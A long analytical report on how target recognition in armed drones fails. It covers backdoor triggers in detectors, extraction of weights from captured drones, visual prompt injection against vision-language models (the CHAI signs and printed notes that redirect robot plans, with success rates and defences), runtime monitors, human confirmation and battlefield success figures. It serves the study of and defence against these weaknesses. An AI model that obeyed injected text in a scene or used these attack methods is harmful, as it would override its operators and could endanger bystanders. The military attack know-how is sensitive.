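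The trigger also has to work outdoors. *DETOUR* (2026) lists the difficulties: the trigger appears at different distances and angles and anywhere in the picture, and rotating it changes the edges a detector reacts to. The trigger also looks smaller from higher up. With the camera from the earlier examples, a trigger half a metre wide covers five pixels from 100 metres up. But the attacker can teach the model to react to something as plain as an orange sheet, which is still recognisable at low resolution, and this gives a backdoor an advantage over the printed patterns on car roofs.

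But plain triggers also occur by accident. If an orange sheet makes the detector miss a vehicle, any orange sheet will do the same, and someone may investigate. *CIS-BA* (2025) tries to avoid this by making the trigger a spatial relation between two objects, such as a person and an umbrella. It also measures the false trigger rate, which is the share of frames without the right relation in which the error still appears. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a helpful control, showing the same trigger to a clean copy of the detector YOLOv5s. If the clean copy also misses the object, the trigger may simply be covering it.

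*BadDet+* reports no known general method designed to remove backdoors from detectors of different types. To look for a backdoor, a drone maker can run two detectors trained on separately collected pictures over the same footage and examine the frames where they disagree. Most disagreements will be ordinary errors, and if both detectors started from the same public model, they may share any backdoor it contains.

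### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that recognises targets on board carries its model with it, and drones often come down in enemy territory. If the maker has installed the same model in a whole series, one intact drone exposes all the others. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for phones and other small devices. An attacker opens one device, reads out the structure and weights of its network (the adjustable values that training has set), computes a white-box attack and uses it on devices they haven't opened. The attacker no longer needs a black-box attack that transfers between different models, because the models are identical.

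How much a stolen model helps an attacker varies. The umbrella patterns that brought a drone with a known tracker within half a metre did not work on commercial drones with unknown trackers, so a stolen model could help a great deal against those drones. In the simulated tests of roof decals, full access to one detector made no visible difference.

Makers encrypt their models to prevent theft, but encryption protects a model only while it is stored, because the drone has to decrypt it to run it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) tested this weakness on phone apps. Its default method captured 12 of 15 decrypted models from memory. The researchers extracted models from 18 apps, but this exposed many more, because 347 apps used the same models and the same protection as those 18.

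A captured drone is harder to study than a phone, which its owner can run as often as necessary, because the drone may be smashed or have a flat battery. Engineers can also load the key that decrypts the model just before take-off and keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. Encryption then protects the model well if the drone is wrecked, but much less well if it lands intact with its battery connected. The drawback is that a drone whose computer briefly loses power in flight can't decrypt its model again.

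Zhang and colleagues accept that some models will leak and try to make each leak less useful. Their method, VeilNN, gives every device a slightly different version of the network. One step changes the singular values of a layer, numbers that describe how strongly it passes on different patterns in its input. They bound the chance that an attack on one version works on another by a constant times

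$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching singular values in the two versions. Small changes hardly affect this number. If every value stays within 10% of the original, $\cos\theta$ is at least 0.98, so by this bound the attack could remain almost as effective. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that changing the weights is not enough, and VeilNN rearranges the layers too.

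Together these steps reduced the success of attacks between devices by 49% on average and by 81% in the best case. Many attacks still worked, and the tests used digital changes too slight for a person to see, not printed patterns. In a preliminary test on a simple network, retraining the model with different settings was the only existing defence that worked. Retraining is expensive for an app maker, but drone firms already do it often to keep up with changes on the battlefield, and each update that changes the network enough makes a stolen model less useful.

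There appears to be no public account of an army computing an attack from a captured drone's model.

### Models that can read

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in text. Software on a drone might ask it which of two roofs is safe to land on and turn the answer into flight commands. Unlike a detector with a fixed set of labels, the model can handle situations that nobody listed in advance. It can also read lettering in the scene, which can confuse an ordinary detector only as a shape. Words in the camera image and words from the operator enter the same network, which can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore write an instruction on a sign that the model may follow, a method called visual prompt injection.

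In *CHAI* (Command Hijacking against Embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one that carried the sign for an emergency landing. In the second, a drone searched for a particular police car. The third involved a self-driving car at a crossing. The attacker could query the model and knew the drone's task and standing instructions, but had no access to the model's internals.

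A language model wrote a list of ten candidate phrases for the sign. A search program then chose the phrase and the colours that changed the model's answer in as many pictures as possible. The team tested the finished signs on pictures that the program had not used, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, freely available InternVL. The figures are the shares of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted:

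| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL often gave the dangerous answer without any sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points in the driving task and 30 in the landing task. For GPT-4o, almost the whole effect came from the sign. The most quoted figure, 95.5% for the police car, comes from the paper's introduction, but the paper's results on the pictures used to design the signs are 92.0% and 92.5%. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gives 68.1% for landing, while the paper gives 72.8%.

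The police car test had the highest success rates, but its attack was the least like giving an order and closer to a decoy. The drone was looking for a Santa Cruz police car, and the attacker put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. The real police car in the scene was unmarked. People also recognise police cars by their lettering, so a human observer might have made the same mistake.

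The landing task is better evidence that written claims can outweigh what the camera shows. In one example, GPT-4o chose the roof with obstacles because a sign there declared it safe, while its answer described the other roof as empty-looking but with no indication that it was safe. Wording mattered most, since signs with poorly chosen words succeeded against GPT-4o in 6% of landing pictures however well the program chose the colours. Well-chosen words raised this to 26% in plain black and white and to 73% in optimised colours. The team does not know why colour matters so much.

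Signs fitted to a single picture did better on that picture, at 84%, but fell to 48% on new ones. As with roof patches, the attacker has to accept a weaker attack to cover unpredictable views.

Burbano and colleagues ran the landing task in a simulator, where the camera's height, angle and light kept changing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when the sign was present. Their physical test used printed signs and a small robot car instead of a drone, with another robot car blocking its way. GPT-4o output the command to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%.

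For the comparison without an attack, the team removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank sign, or one with harmless words, would have been a better control. GPT-4o's explanations cite the words on the sign as a reason to proceed, even after noting that the car might collide, so the text probably caused the error. However, a close-range test in a corridor provides little evidence of whether a drone could read such signs from the air. With the camera from the earlier examples, a letter one metre tall covers ten pixels from 100 metres up.

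### Further tests and defences

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note, then asked a model to plan a robot arm's movements without moving the arm. The control note, which wished the reader a nice day, never produced an error that matched an attacker's goal. Notes with false instructions succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These figures are less certain than the 1,800 trials per model suggest, because the trials were ten repeats of 180 combinations of note, layout and command.

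Notes that only looked like labels always failed. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked best, with success rates between 57% and 80% on the first two models. More detailed commands from the real operator didn't help. When the command included the sorting rule, Gemini followed false notes in 41% of trials, compared with 21% for the shortest command, because the notes could then replace that rule with another.

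The team also tried three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the model again whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text before the model gets the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly here, but the notes were clearly printed and not designed to evade the text detector. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested newer models with an attack that adapts to the model's answers. Without a defence, it succeeded in 47% of cases against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and in 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the defences tested, including several that extract and filter the text first, brought the rate close to zero for all three. These results make it hard to dismiss *CHAI* just because GPT-4o is an old model,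 though they don't directly measure the risk to drones because the tasks did not involve robots.

Ignoring all text is also dangerous, because some signs are true. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, gave models both misleading text and helpful warnings. A filter that removed every instruction from the picture blocked all the helpful ones along with the misleading ones. Without a filter, many models read the text correctly but ignored it when they made a plan. This seems to contradict *CHAI* because the two studies tested different things. Chang and colleagues gave the model an explicit command that conflicted with the text, which in their basic test was plain white lettering in a corner of the picture. In *CHAI*, the model mostly had to choose an action, and the sign was optimised. When Chang and colleagues repeated *CHAI*'s rooftop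 case, a Qwen model did choose the crowded roof with the sign, though this was a single illustration.

Their own defence uses three queries. The model first lists all text and symbols in the scene, then judges whether they are helpful or misleading, and then makes a plan. Across image editing and robot tasks, this cut the success rate of misleading text to 2.5% on average, while most models still followed more than 95% of helpful warnings. However, if the judging step accepts a sign as helpful, the planning step ignores the operator's command and follows only the sign, so an attacker whose sign passes the judging step gains full control of the plan. Three queries also take about three times as long as one, which is a bigger problem for a diving drone than for a hovering one.

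Another approach changes the model's internal signals to remove the effect of injected text. *AVERT* (2026) assumes an attacker with full access to the undefended model, but someone who recovers an intact drone could also study the defence.

Burbano and colleagues doubt that filters can solve the problem, because a robot in a public street must sometimes obey a stranger's sign, such as one held up by a road worker. They argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction fits the surroundings and the robot's mission. When a drone is landing, an independent check for people and obstacles could override the model, whatever is written on a sign.

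### How soon drones will carry such models

GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years for most drones to have today's best general-purpose capabilities, which means 2027 to 2029 at the earliest. This estimate considers only whether the models can fit on a drone. GovAI also finds that general-purpose models are still less capable and slower than human pilots.

Visible-text attacks could matter sooner than that, because models well short of the frontier can read signs. The version of InternVL in *CHAI* has about eight billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 4 gigabytes, which could realistically fit in a small onboard computer's memory, though the team ran the model on a desktop machine. Drones with a good data link can already query a larger model remotely. GovAI expects militaries to begin with remote computing and small numbers of large, expensive aircraft,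 and to accept less robust systems first where no civilians or friendly troops are near. Cheap strike drones with a short list of target classes will probably be the last to become vulnerable to these attacks.

The choice of model also affects how much an opponent knows. According to GovAI, leading American companies may refuse to let their models run on drones in combat zones because someone could steal the weights. Developers can instead use open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and retrain without that permission. The best of these are Chinese. If they do, an opponent could test signs against the same base model without capturing a drone.

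## Recognising a fault in flight and responding to it

Some recognition errors will occur however carefully a drone's maker has trained the detector and protected the model. The damage then depends on whether the drone can detect the error and whether it has a fallback that is safer than carrying on.

### Deciding when not to attack

The simplest safeguard is abstention, which means taking no action on any box whose confidence score is below a threshold. Suppose a drone's detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. These are made-up but plausible results:

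| Threshold | Targets attacked | Targets missed | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that hit a real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 12 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 55 | 2 | 96% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 prevents 33 false engagements, but the drone misses 15 more targets. Raising it again to 0.9 prevents only ten more false engagements, and the drone misses another 30 targets.

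Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a false engagement is than a missed target. Let $c_F$ be the harm of attacking the wrong object, $c_M$ the harm of letting a target go, and $p$ the chance that the object is a target. Attacking does $(1-p)c_F$ of harm on average and holding back does $p\,c_M$, so the drone should attack only if

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a false engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, $p$ has to exceed 0.9. Counting each miss as 1 and each false engagement as 9, the harm totals for the table's three thresholds are 415, 133 and 73, so the highest threshold is best. If both errors were equally bad, the totals would be 55, 37 and 57, and a threshold of 0.7 would be best.

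Engineers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which weighs the two errors equally. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but on an armed drone it treats a wrongful attack as no worse than a missed one. The rule also requires $p$ to be a real probability. Most errors made by the Air Force program whose confidence far exceeded its accuracy could have passed even a high threshold.

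### Evidence from outside the detector

A confidence score comes from the same network that may have made the error. A second detector can provide a separate check, with the drone attacking only when both detect a target. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, adding a second detector of equal quality with fully independent errors would cut false engagements from 45 to about two, while reducing the targets attacked only from 90 to 81. That is much better than raising the threshold to 0.9. But if 36 of the 45 false alarms are objects that look like trucks from above, both detectors will probably misclassify them, leaving at least 36 false engagements.

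A monitor needs information about the scene that does not come from the software it checks. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a monitor for an air taxi that looks for points on the route where the aircraft is likely to fail. The monitor's instructions describe the surroundings using objects that the aircraft's own software has detected. If that software misses a power line, the monitor may have no way to detect it.

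Checking whether a detected object's size, speed and position are plausible takes fewer resources. With the camera from the earlier examples at an altitude of 100 metres, a box 200 pixels long corresponds to an object 20 metres long, which is too long to be a car. At 30 frames a second, a box that jumps 100 pixels between two frames implies a speed of 300 metres a second. In both cases, either the box or the altitude estimate is wrong. A stored map can also rule out a truck in the middle of a lake. PercepGuard and VisionGuard work on similar principles, and the umbrella attack got past them by keeping the error physically plausible.

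*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) monitored the whole aircraft by combining 44 rules about normal flight with a majority vote between five statistical models. In simulation, this detected an average of 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault, including engine failures, sensor failures and heavy wind, with few false alarms. This detection rate can't be assumed to apply to recognition errors, because a drone can fly normally towards the wrong vehicle.

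### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor can also try to reject images unlike the detector's training images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for an aircraft finding a runway on its landing approach. They ran a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen in training. It made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard requiring an overlap of 0.7 with the true box.

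The team then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the limits of a normal approach. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and rejected images with values that were rare in the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with the ranges recorded during correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose values fell outside those ranges.

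All figures in the table are shares of the 2,212 images. The last column gives the errors one would expect to catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and orientation | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
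| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected so many correct outputs that the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

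The monitor of image properties did much better when the team degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor rejected every one. The monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7% of images. In the thickest fog, the image monitor rejected 95% of images, although the detector was right about most of them. But it mostly missed moderate blur like that caused by frosted glass. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of those images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0%. The monitor can therefore help determine whether a drone should rely on its camera at all, but it is poor at picking out individual wrong boxes.

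Gradual changes need a different approach, because each image may look almost the same as the one before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time spans to detect both a sudden lighting failure and the slow growth of crops. Some errors also occur on familiar images. In the earlier example of a drone over the wrong site, the picture of the dairy's steel tank was ordinary, so nothing in it would lead this kind of monitor to reject it.

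### Handing control to a simpler program

Engineers can't yet prove that a neural network will always give safe commands. Runtime assurance gets around this by letting a simpler, verified program take over when the aircraft approaches a limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term. NASA developed the approach on small drones between 2015 and 2017, with functions for avoiding the ground, staying inside a boundary and making forced landings. This work led to a technical standard published by the standards organisation ASTM.

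The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269-21, divides the system into five parts:

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the mission, for example with a neural network that nobody has fully verified |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the monitor and the fallback use them |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits |
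| Switch | Passes on commands from either the complex function or the fallback |
| Recovery function | Serves as the fallback and keeps the aircraft in a safe state |

All parts except the complex function need enough evidence behind them to meet the required safety level. The monitor also has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit, so ASTM distinguishes the limit itself from an earlier trigger threshold. A turning drone shows the difference. At speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, with $g$ the acceleration of gravity, an aircraft in a level turn has a turning radius of

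$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

A drone flying at 20 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees has a turning radius of 41 metres. If the monitor and switch take half a second to respond, it travels another 10 metres before it starts to turn. A drone flying straight at a boundary must trigger the turn at least 51 metres before it, and earlier still if its position is uncertain. A wider margin is safer but causes more needless takeovers. The 2017 edition of the standard warned that needless takeovers undermine users' confidence.

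Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report a flight test of the principle on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter adapted for experiments. Their system, Guardrails, continually simulates what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now. For limits on altitude and airspace, the manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The remaining margin is

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T} h(\varphi_b(\theta,x)),\; h_b(\varphi_b(T,x))\right\}$$

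where $x$ is the aircraft's current state and $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ its predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. $h$ is positive within the limits, and $h_b$ is positive once the turn is complete. A positive result means that the aircraft can still turn back in time $T$ without crossing a limit. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gradually mixes more of the backup command into the pilot's command, whereas the ASTM design switches from one source to the other.

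In September 2024 the team completed 14 test scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In one test the software held the jet between about 5,700 and 6,900 metres. In another it kept the jet out of closed airspace while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to bank towards it. Guardrails capped the commanded acceleration, but the aircraft responded with a slight lag and overshoot, so its actual acceleration went over the limit by fractions of a g.

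The test shows that a monitor can enforce limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration against a stubborn pilot. On an armed drone, such a monitor could keep the aircraft inside a permitted area as long as its position estimate was right. It couldn't detect a dive at the wrong vehicle, because the mission calls for diving at a vehicle. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets, which takes over from a human pilot and contains no machine learning, has the same limitation.

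### Choosing a fallback

A drone can't switch itself off in the air when its monitor raises an alarm. Each fallback needs something to work, and each brings a danger of its own:

| Fallback | What it needs | Under jamming | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | A position reference and battery power | Some drones drift without satellite navigation | The drone is easy to shoot down and its battery runs out |
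| Return | A good position estimate all the way home | May fail without satellite navigation | The drone reveals its launch site and brings its explosive back |
| Land | Clear ground below | Usually still possible | The drone may land on people, or an opponent may recover it intact |
| Abort the attack | Time and room to turn away | Usually still possible | An armed drone stays in the air and needs somewhere safe to go |
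| Ask a person | A working link and time for an answer | Impossible without the link | The drone comes closer to the target while it waits |

UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* notes that electronic warfare disrupts both satellite navigation and the control link. This can leave a drone unable either to return home or to ask a person what to do. Hovering isn't a reliable fallback either, because some drones need satellite signals to hover and fixed-wing drones can't hover at all.

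The drone can still land or abort under jamming, but to land it needs a camera good enough to find clear ground. If fog caused the alarm, the drone may not detect people below it.

An abort has to start early enough for the drone to turn away. At 20 metres a second and with a turning radius of 41 metres, a drone must begin its turn at least 20 metres from a vehicle to miss it by 5 metres. If the drone takes half a second to respond, the alarm has to come at least 30 metres out, or 1.5 seconds before impact. Diving drones are often faster, and the turning radius grows with the square of the speed.

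Cautious fallbacks also make a weapon easier to defeat. If a drone aborted whenever it lost its link, an opponent could protect any target with a jammer. Terminal guidance was meant to solve this problem, so designers have a reason to let the drone continue. But an expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Continuing is safest when a person has already marked the target and the drone has only seconds left to fly, and most dangerous when the drone still has to find a target itself.

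### Asking a person to confirm

The case for human confirmation is that an operator may have information the model lacks, such as that friendly troops entered a village that morning, or may recognise a fire engine when the detector has no such class. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. In the US test described earlier, people working with software were right far more often than the software alone.

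Critics reply that people under pressure may simply approve what the machine proposes. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that when a drone rapidly lists targets, a fighter pilot could overlook a civilian aircraft among them. Two experiments with simulated tasks give very different estimates of this risk.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from software or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the software's answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for members of the public of similar age and education.

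The study's better-known figures are 3.9% and 9.0%. These are lower because they appear to be percentages of all easy rounds with software advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials. This figure seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, since it is based on 516 trials, about as many as all the easy rounds with software advice. It is therefore weak evidence that cadets distrust software.

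*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong.

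Neither study directly reports how many wrong identifications a person would approve, because some people make the same mistake as the machine without its help. If the cadets were as accurate under time pressure as they were during practice (77%), they would have ended up agreeing with about 31% of the software's wrong answers. The same calculation gives about 66% for Holbrook and colleagues' participants.

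The difference is probably largely due to what people could check. The cadets could compare a visible wing with a guide, while the other group had only a fleeting memory. People in the second study who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer (49 out of 100) than those who did not (66). Poor video should have a similar effect, because it takes away the operator's means of checking. In some of the cadets' harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, so they couldn't verify the advice at all.

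Drone operators may do worse than the cadets did. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the drone's box first. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, so a maker's claims about reliability could make operators defer more. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task was not a model of real military targeting.

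People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

An operator can best confirm a target before the final approach, while the link still works and there is time to look. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 140 metres while the operator takes seven seconds to decide. If the operator approves the target when the drone is one kilometre away, the drone arrives 50 seconds later. A bus may have stopped beside the target by then, and the operator may no longer be able to call off the attack.

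## Success and failure rates recorded in war and in purchase trials

A drone can recognise the right vehicle and still do no damage because its battery runs out on the way or its explosive fails to go off. Published success rates usually cover the whole mission, so readers can use them to judge recognition only if someone also recorded why each drone failed.

### Six stages of an attack

| Stage | What has to happen | Typical failures |
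|---|---|---|
| Launch | The drone takes off under control | Faulty receiver, battery or launcher |
| Transit | It reaches the target area | Jamming, weather, air defences, navigation errors |
| Finding | A pilot or detector picks out the right object | Missed detection, misidentification, decoy |
| Lock | The pilot or tracker keeps hold of it | Lost lock, lost video |
| Hit | The drone strikes it | Steering error, obstacle, sudden movement of the target |
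| Effect | The explosive goes off and does damage | Faulty fuse, impact on a well-armoured part |

If $p_i$ is the share of drones that complete stage $i$, counted among those that reached it, the share that complete the mission is

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6$$

If a mission depends on five stages, each with an independent 90% chance of success, it succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Adding a sixth stage lowers this to 53%, so the mission fails nearly half the time.

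For the same reason, a better classifier may barely change the total. If 60% of drones survive transit, 80% of the explosives work and each of the other four stages succeeds 90% of the time, the total is 31%. A new detector that raises the finding stage from 90% to 99% brings the total to 35%, while protection against jamming that raises transit from 60% to 90% brings it to 47%.

### One pilot's count

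*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one of the few wartime counts with a clear definition of success. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 with an FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. He counted a sortie as a success if the drone reached, correctly identified and hit the intended target, and its charge went off.

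| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Success | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit, but the charge did not go off | About 10% |
| Lost to the team's own side's jamming, without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else | About 10% (the remainder) |

The last row assumes that no sortie belongs under two headings. It must include dead batteries, crashes into trees and power lines, signals blocked by hills, and any attacks on the wrong object. A pilot identified the targets here, and identification mistakes can account for at most about one sortie in ten. Jamming caused three times that number of losses.

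Jajcay doesn't give the number of sorties, so the precision of his percentages is unknown. When he includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming, the success rate drops to between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team declined between 30% and 53% of requests. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, which crews usually found while preparing them. If none of those drones counted as sorties and nobody could repair them, about 32 of every 100 drones the team unpacked succeeded.

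The targets were also fairly easy. Most had already been hit by a mortar or by a bomb dropped from another drone, and the FPV drone was sent to finish destroying them. Fewer than a tenth of missions were precision strikes that no other weapon could have made.

### The figures for terminal guidance

Much higher success rates circulate for drones with terminal guidance. The best-known figures come from the think tank CSIS, which reports that onboard guidance raises success from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS bases this on interviews and says that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the numbers. It does not give the number of flights or the period covered.

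| Figure from | Without guidance | With guidance | Who supplied it | Number of flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | | Front-line operators | Not given |
| CSIS, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | | Front-line operators | Not given |
| CSIS, effect of guidance | 10–20% | 70–80% | Soldiers and companies | Not given |
| Kyiv Independent, one brigade | 20% | 80% | The maker, The Fourth Law | Not given |
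| Jajcay | 43% | | A pilot | Not given |

The gain depends heavily on the starting point. CSIS puts it at three to four times, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with the skilled pilots in the same study, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. This fits the claim that guidance makes up for a lack of skill, so a unit of experienced pilots should expect much less from it.

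The rows may not be independent either. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, gave the Kyiv Independent its figure, which he called preliminary, and he was also one of the people CSIS interviewed. CSIS's statement that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine comes from the same set of interviews. Eight or nine drones per target correspond to a success rate of 11% to 13%, which agrees with the other figures but may not independently confirm them.

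Jajcay's breakdown allows a rough check of whether 80% is plausible. In his team, 53 of every 100 drones hit the target and 43 exploded, so the charge worked in about 81% of hits. If terminal guidance had saved every sortie lost to enemy jamming, and the charges had been just as reliable, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 68%. That estimate is generous, because a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen the target has nothing to lock on to. To reach 80% by his definition, the team would also have had to eliminate almost every other failure.

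The higher figures probably rest on an easier definition of success. CSIS notes that operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit a tank or a trench, but perhaps not the weak spot. The percentages might also leave out drones that never got a lock. If only half of all drones get a lock and 80% of those hit, 40% of launches succeed. Better fuses would also raise the success rate. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right without the flight records.

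Later accounts can inflate a figure further. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* cites an estimate by Kate Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, and infers a twelve-fold increase in killing power. But if the number of drones stays the same and half of them become three or four times as likely to hit, the number of hits rises only by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

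*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, also relies on people at the front. Watling and Reynolds call it field notes rather than an academic study. They visited five brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, so any loss rate quoted from it is best read as an estimate for those units at that time. Ukrainian officers told researchers for another RUSI study that about a tenth of long-range drones reach their targets in attacks on well-defended sites, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine often chooses undefended sites, so the rate for all long-range attacks should be higher. Better target recognition in the last seconds of flight can add only a few hits where air defences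 stop most of the drones.

### What operators and developers say goes wrong

According to interviews in the CSIS study, portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and signals can arrive two to three seconds late. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 20 to 30 metres. Terminal guidance is meant to solve these link problems. A guided drone can avoid both, so it may hit more often than a piloted one even if its software recognises vehicles less well than the pilot does.

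The manufacturer who called the technology raw said the main difficulty with quadcopters was getting them close enough to lock on, while guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The manufacturer also reported trouble with moving targets. According to makers' figures relayed by CSIS, however, the widely used VGI-9 system can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and another system, ZIR, can hit targets moving at up to 64. The makers' figures may reflect the best results under good conditions, and the manufacturer's account typical conditions at the front.

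*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Euromaidan Press article, cites an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The developers had trained the model on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but it still overlooked a lot. A programmer with the National Guard partly blamed cameras that put too few pixels on the target. Neither the officer nor the programmer gave a failure rate.

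In the same article, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, said that his company's model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. He showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each one, lower for those in the background and up to 90% for some close to the camera. These figures look like confidence scores rather than a measured success rate.

Bad weather mostly prevents missions from starting. Jajcay writes that wind, rain, snow and fog all ground the drones, and that few had night vision, although winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. A success rate per sortie doesn't count the missions prevented by weather or darkness. A detector that works in fog would let a team fly more sorties, if the aircraft could also cope with the weather, but it might lower the success rate per sortie because the added flights would be difficult.

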